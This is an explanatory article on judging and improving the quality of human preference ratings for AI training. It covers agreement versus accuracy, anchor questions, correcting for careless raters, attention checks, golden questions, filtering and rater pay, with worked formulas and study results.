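In the study, 160 people each compared pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, five with the tool and five on an ordinary screen. They chose the answer that the dataset lists as preferred 66.3% of the time with the tool and 61.6% without it. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the analysis left out responses from people who were completely certain.

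Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average, so 100 comparisons would take an extra half hour and yield about five more matches. If raters' errors were independent, a majority of three people on the ordinary screen would reach about 67%, but would need three times as many judgments. The tool may therefore be worth the extra time when answers are hard to compare. Several participants found it distracting for simple answers.

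The accuracy figures measure agreement with HH-RLHF's labels, which other researchers consider noisy, so the answer that matches the label isn't always the better one. The study also used only ten pairs. The researchers removed pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 30 words or needed specialist knowledge, so the results don't show whether the tool reduces the preference for longer answers or helps with technical ones.

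In a smaller study with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full tool, 65.7% without the links, and about 63% without the grey shading. Each version had only 108 judgments, too few to show that either feature improves accuracy.

Splitting answers into claims hides headings and bold text, which should make formatting less influential, but it can also hide tone, structure and how an argument fits together. Shi and colleagues say the tool is unsuitable for judging such qualities, and acknowledge that the AI preparing the claims could introduce its own bias. Raters who read only the darkest claims are also taking a new shortcut, which depends on the AI's relevance ratings.

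*PrivacyAlign* limits this risk by withholding the AI's help until raters have recorded and explained their own judgment. They then see an AI comparison of the information in each response and can revise their answer. The comparison can point out something they missed without influencing their first choice, although it may still influence the revised one. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) uses no AI help at this stage and instead has raters highlight passages in both responses before they choose. This makes it harder to choose without looking at the text, but a rater in a hurry can still highlight the first sentence of each response.

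## Telling careful rankings from careless ones

Screening raters can't guarantee that they will read the answers, so developers also check the rankings they collect, commonly by measuring how often raters agree. But agreement measures reliability, not validity. If raters share a shortcut, they can agree more often while ranking less accurately.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

If two raters each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs. Both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%.

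Now suppose each rater gets tired and picks the longer answer on a random 80% of pairs, while judging the other 20% as well as before. The longer answer is better in half of all pairs, so going by length is right half the time. Each rater's accuracy falls to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%. But both raters go by length on 64% of pairs, where they always agree. On another 32%, only one goes by length, and they agree half the time. On the last 4%, both judge carefully and agree 58% of the time. Agreement across all pairs rises to 82%.

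Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, here 50%. Kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.65 as the raters get worse.

To detect this, a developer has to compare the raters with something other than each other. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained in-house raters scored each AI answer, and raters with more experience scored 210 of the same answers. The regular raters matched the experienced ones 91% of the time on average, while all three regular raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting only how often the regular raters agreed with one another, although the experienced raters could share a shortcut too.

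A developer can also compare raters' choices with those a shortcut would produce. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared answers from various models with those from a fixed baseline model, and made sure that half were longer than the baseline's and half shorter. Always picking the longer answer matched the raters' choices 43% of the time, and always picking the shorter one matched 53%, so these raters did not generally reward length.

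### What published agreement figures mean

In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), twelve students and researchers compared versions of an AI answer that had the same advertisement in different positions. The paper reports reliability of 0.975 for advertisements labelled as sponsored and 0.966 for unlabelled ones, which both sound close to perfect.

Both are split-half figures. The researchers randomly divided the 258 conversations into two halves, used each half to estimate how much people liked each of four positions, and correlated the two sets of scores. They then replaced the correlation $\rho$ with $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, a standard adjustment for using only half the data at a time. They did this for 100 random splits.

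The results show that the average preference among the four positions hardly depends on which conversations the researchers used, but not how reliable a single judgment is. The dataset has 18,576 judgments, exactly one for each question about each pair, so it can't show how often two raters agree. A shortcut that all 12 raters shared would also appear in both halves. The best AI model, trained on part of the data, correctly predicted only 51% of individual judgments (A, B or a tie) with the label and 56% without it.

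Ai and colleagues say their figures do not define a ceiling on human performance. Agreement between individual raters does not define one either. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. A fourth such rater would agree with that majority on 61% of pairs, but a perfect judge would agree on 78%. In *HREF*, each rater matched the majority of three others 67.0% of the time, while an AI judge with access to a human-written answer matched it 67.9% of the time. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) argues against treating human agreement as an upper limit, but warns that AI judges can be more consistent than people while repeating systematic biases.

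Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts compared six AI systems, several of them similar in quality. The same raters agreed substantially more when the researchers restricted the analysis to one strong, one medium and one weak system.

### Estimating the careless share with an anchor question

An anchor question shows how many rankings ignore content without requiring anyone to know the right answer to the main question. In *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, Atsusaka and Kim put one next to their question about identity. It asked people to rank four communities from smallest to largest: household, neighbourhood, city or town, and state. The estimate takes four steps:

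1. Shuffle the items for each person. Someone who ignores the content will then get the right order one time in 24, whatever pattern they follow.
2. Count the correct rankings. Atsusaka and Kim found 754 out of 1,082, or 69.7%.
3. Allow for luck. If a share $s$ of rankings ignore the content and all the others are correct, the expected share of correct rankings is $(1-s) + s/24$.
4. Solve for $s$. This gives (1 − 0.697)/(1 − 1/24) = 0.316, or 31.6%.

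People who missed the anchor also followed the layout more often. Among them, 13.1% ranked the communities from top to bottom and 7.0% from bottom to top, compared with 6.5% and 3.8% of those who got it right.

The calculation counts honest mistakes as carelessness. If 10% of careful people had put the communities in the wrong order, the true share of careless rankings would be about 24%, not 31.6%.

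### Correcting the results

Once a developer has estimated $s$, they can remove the dilution from an average:

$$\text{corrected} = \frac{\text{observed} - s \times \text{random value}}{1 - s}.$$

The random value is the average result of shuffled, unread rankings. It is 0.5 for a choice between two answers and 2.5 for an average rank among four items. In the earlier example, unread rankings reduced an 80% preference to 70.5%. The correction gives (0.705 − 0.316 × 0.5)/0.684 = 0.80, the original preference.

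The correction makes the margin of error about 1.46 times as wide, even before allowing for uncertainty in $s$, and doesn't recover lost information. The corrected 80% describes only the people who ranked carefully. If the others had no preference, the uncorrected 70.5% describes the whole group.

The same share can enter a reward model's loss. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assess raters with the same mixture of careful judgments and coin flips, but a developer could also use it in training. The loss for one pair would be

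$$L = -\log\left[(1-s)\,\sigma(r_{\text{higher}} - r_{\text{lower}}) + \frac{s}{2}\right].$$

With $s$ at 31.6%, a score gap of 1.39 now predicts that 70.5% of raters will choose the better answer. The reward model can therefore learn the careful raters' gap of 1.39, instead of 0.87, from the diluted data. The new loss also limits the effect of surprising choices. If a rater chooses an answer that the Bradley-Terry model gives only a 1% chance, the ordinary loss is 4.61 and the new one is 1.80.

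When a rater doesn't read a list, all of its pairs are affected, so it makes more sense to apply the share to the whole ranking:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = (1-s)\,P_{\text{Plackett-Luce}}(\text{ranking}) + \frac{s}{K!}.$$

In the earlier example with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, a careful rater is unlikely to submit the order C, B, A. At the same $s$, this formula gives a 70% chance that someone who submitted it hadn't read the answers, compared with 15% for A, B, C. Training would therefore give C, B, A less influence. But a careful rater with an unusual preference would also lose influence, which matters most on questions where people legitimately disagree.

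### When an anchor question misleads

Using the estimate this way assumes that the share of careless rankings is the same in the anchor question and the main one, though different people may be careless each time.

This assumption is doubtful for long AI answers. Four place names take seconds to read but four long answers take minutes, so many raters might answer the short anchor properly and then skip the long answers. The estimate would then be too low. Atsusaka and Kim generally prefer to err in this direction, because too small a correction leaves the results closer to indifference rather than exaggerating people's preferences.

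An anchor that looks like a trick can have the opposite effect. Two seemingly easy tasks produced estimates of 58.5%, when respondents had to rank four words alphabetically, and 48.6%, when they had to put them in an order given in the question. Atsusaka and Kim suspect that people recognised the tricks and chose not to answer properly. But some may have tried and made a mistake, since those who got the given order wrong took a median of 34.0 seconds, slightly longer than the 32.5 seconds of those who got it right.

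The choice of check can change the result considerably. The last column shows what each estimate would do to an observed preference of 70.5%:

| Check in the identity survey | Estimated share of careless rankings | Corrected preference |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 14–15% | 74% |
| Ranking communities by size | 31.6% | 80% |
| Repeating the identity question | 34% | 81% |
| Copying a given order | 48.6% | 90% |
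| Ranking words alphabetically | 58.5% | 99% |

An anchor for AI outputs should therefore take about as much work as the real task. For example, a developer could plant increasingly serious errors in three copies of a good answer and keep the length and formatting the same. The errors would have to be clear enough for careful raters to find but not obvious from the opening lines.

Even a good anchor can't correct for every shortcut. Shuffling the answers doesn't stop raters from ranking by length, so the formula can't correct for that habit. A rater who always puts the longest answer first will pass an anchor in which the better answers are longer. A rater who sorts only the best and worst of four answers, and leaves the other two as shown, gets a shuffled anchor right half the time, so the estimate misses about half of these rankings.

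### Attention checks and golden questions

Attention checks often tell people to select a particular answer to show they have read the instructions. These checks work well for finding careless people only if the same people are careless throughout, and people's attention seems to vary too much for that. In the identity survey, the correlation between failing one check and failing the other was only 0.25, and 36.5% of those who failed the first also failed the second.

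The checks missed most of the people who got the community ranking wrong. Only 21% of them failed the first check, and 26% failed the second. Of the people who failed the first check, 53% had ranked the communities correctly, as had 45% of those who failed the second. Dropping everyone who failed a check barely changed the results. Political party then had an average rank of 3.04 out of 4, compared with 3.27 under the anchor correction.

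Checks that look like ordinary work may be more useful. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) paid 90 people on the recruitment platform Prolific to choose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, in which one response was clearly safer. These looked like the other pairs for half of the raters, while the other half saw them with an added instruction to select a particular response.

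| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Golden questions separated the raters by 11 percentage points and explicit instructions by 7. With 45 raters in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The explicit instructions appeared at the end of the user's prompt and could contradict the task, so they may also have confused careful raters. One instruction was to select a response that recommended posting hurtful comments, although the raters' job was to choose the safer response.

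Golden questions can also miss careless raters. The researchers chose pairs on which a reward model was almost certain, so if the model's scores depend on a surface cue, a rater who relies on the same cue may pass. A rater may also get a clear-cut pair right by skimming, so passing doesn't show that they read close pairs carefully.

### Repeated items, expert review and minimum times

Developers can also show a rater the same pair twice. In the model from *How Humans Help LLMs*, the probability of getting the same choice both times is

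$$P(\text{same choice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-s)(1-\delta)}{2},$$

where $\delta/2$ is how often a careful rater reverses their choice. Suppose a rater repeats 84% of their choices. If careful raters never change their minds, about 32% of this rater's judgments are careless. If careful raters reverse 10% of their choices, the estimate is only 15%. A developer who ignores honest changes of mind will therefore penalize careful people who judge difficult pairs.

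One way to find careless raters is to have an expert review some of each rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that on three of four preference datasets, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 judgments per rater to identify careless raters reliably. Many of the pairs were close in quality, so a careful rater could easily disagree with the expert. Having raters judge the same items twice can require fewer checks, because each rater is compared with themselves. But this method misses raters who always pick the longer answer, since they will make the same choices both times.

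Minimum response times catch people who answer faster than anyone could read, but are less useful for catching slower raters who aren't paying attention. In the identity survey, people who ranked the communities correctly took a median of 27.3 seconds and those who got them wrong took 23.2, so no cutoff would have separated the groups well. For the first attention check, the medians were 15.8 and 9.2 seconds. A minimum time should also depend on the length of the answers, and even then it could exclude fast readers or people who stop once they find a serious error.

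Records of how people read are also hard to interpret. De Langis and colleagues found that rereading was more common among raters who agreed with one another, but going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. They interpret the back-and-forth as indecision, so a developer who treated it as proof of care would be rewarding hesitation. Filtering out raters who disagreed would also remove some of the people who compared the responses most.

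### Whom filtering removes

Dropping raters makes the most sense when a small group is responsible for most of the bad data. Ghafouri and colleagues found no such group in PluriHarms. Raters' inconsistency varied continuously, so a cutoff would have separated people who behaved much alike.

Filtering can also change whose preferences the data represent. In the identity survey, people with a postgraduate degree were about 21 percentage points less likely to miss the community ranking than people with no college education, after the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Removing everyone who missed it would therefore have made the sample more educated. Filtering rankings of AI outputs in the same way could skew the data towards the answers that more educated people prefer.

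Strict pass marks remove good raters. *CounterCount* (2026), a study in which people counted features in images, screened its raters with questions that had known answers. The researchers calculated that requiring a perfect score would have wrongly rejected about a fifth of otherwise excellent raters for one error in eight trials, so they accepted a slightly lower score.

A developer can avoid some of these losses by giving doubtful rankings less weight or having someone else redo them. In *LLMAdBench*, raters had to say which version placed the advertisement earlier and copy out its text. When a record failed either check, the researchers collected a replacement, so the dataset lost no comparisons to careless first raters.

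### Choosing, training and paying raters

A qualification test screens raters before they start. Lyu and colleagues gave one to 50 people and recruited 16 of them. To pass, people had to get at least 9 of 10 easy pairs right. Someone guessing between two options would pass such a test about 1% of the time, while someone who gets 95% of easy pairs right would pass 91% of the time. So the test screens out guessers well, but it can't show whether the people who pass will stay careful.

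Those raters earned $16 an hour and spent about three minutes on each judgment, yet each matched the majority of the others only 67% of the time. Agreement ranged from 59.5% for open questions to 74.3% for reasoning about numbers, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the task rather than carelessness.

Crowdworkers may struggle with long texts even when researchers take precautions. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check that was meant to be simple and visible, although the researchers had screened them, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. After spending almost £800, the researchers concluded that crowdworkers were unsuitable for long inputs that call for subjective judgment. Two AI models passed the same check, so it wouldn't catch a worker who pasted the task into a chatbot.

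*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowdworkers and AI models with the human coders from 14 social science papers. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the crowdworkers' agreement with the coders averaged 0.199 and the AI models' averaged 0.329. The AI models agreed with the coders more than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 papers. But the task was to categorise texts, not to say which answer was better. And if a developer wants to know what ordinary users like, disagreement with experts isn't necessarily a mistake.

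Training and feedback are common, but few studies measure their effect. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained its raters, gave them attention tests and asked them to explain 28% of their choices in writing. Raters who did poor work mostly got extra guidance, but the project also removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. Some raters had copied and pasted their explanations or were suspected of using AI to write them, so a written reason doesn't prove that someone read the answers. The project used all these measures together, so it's hard to tell how much each one helped.

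Clear instructions may also reduce what a reward model learns from surface cues. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn cues such as text format. Writing down the intended preference for each pair helped avoid this and improved labels made by AI. Agreement was higher when people guided the AI's labelling than when people or AI labelled alone. Written preferences still need a separate test with human raters.

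Bonuses give raters a reason to be careful, but a rater who knows the pass mark may do just enough to reach it. *How Humans Help LLMs* examines how far the developer's results under different pay schemes fall short of the ideal case, in which the developer can see exactly how careful each rater is. If $n$ judgments are checked, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with an all-or-nothing bonus and $1/n$ with pay that rises steadily with the rater's score. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay.

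These results are theoretical and apply to raters who respond exactly as the model assumes. The experiment with golden questions offered every rater the same bonus, half of the base pay, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. A direct test would randomly assign raters to different pay schemes and compare their accuracy on questions that don't affect their pay.
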